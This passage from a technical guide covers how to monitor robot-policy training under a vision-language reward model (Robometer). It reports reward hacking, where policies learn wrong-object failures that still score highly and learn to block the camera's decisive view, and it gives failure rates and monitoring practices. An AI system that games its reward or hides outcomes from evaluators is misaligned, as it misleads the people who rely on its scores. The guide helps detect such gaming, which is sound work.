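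Because the labels depend on the limits chosen, the designer should repeat the comparison with several limits. Fan and colleagues mainly use a limit of 200 newtons for contact between the target object and the furniture, with an alternative of 50 newtons for fragile objects. Knocking a mug against a shelf with 80 newtons counts as harmful only under the lower limit. When Luo and colleagues varied the distance that counted as opening the wrong drawer from 5 to 50 mm, Robometer still produced 8 to 11 points more wrong-object failures than the completion signal.

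### What to monitor during training

Luo and colleagues recommend monitoring training with measurements that don't depend on the reward. A practical way is to run the policy on a fixed set of held-out scenes at regular intervals and use the simulator, extra sensors or inspection to record what happened. The designer should keep these records out of the reward, because a policy can learn to exploit a measurement it is trained on.

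The record should include:

- successes, divided into those with and without a fault;
- each fault counted over all executions, since a success can also involve the wrong drawer or a broken glass;
- the average reward for each outcome, which shows whether a fault still scores above what it competes with;
- how often the arm blocks the decisive view, since a policy can learn to do this.

A test with few trials can miss a large change. In an earlier real-robot test by Luo and colleagues, with 40 trials per policy, wrong-object failures rose from 22.5% before training to 37.5% after it, but the difference could have been chance. Their later test used 120 trials per condition and gave a clear result. A designer who can run only a few trials at each stage can combine the results from several stages, or inspect the highest-scoring executions first. In one drawer study, 13 of the 16 executions that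 Robometer scored highest were wrong-object failures.

Where possible, the designer should also train a comparison policy on the simulator's completion signal. Some faults become more common because the robot does more, such as opened upper drawers, which rose by 5 points under that signal. A larger rise under the vision-language reward suggests that the reward itself is at fault. The designer should then stop the run and change the reward, even if success is still improving. Stopping early limits the damage but does not prevent it. In the same drawer study, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points after 10 rounds of training, 2.0 after 20 and 3.8 after 40.
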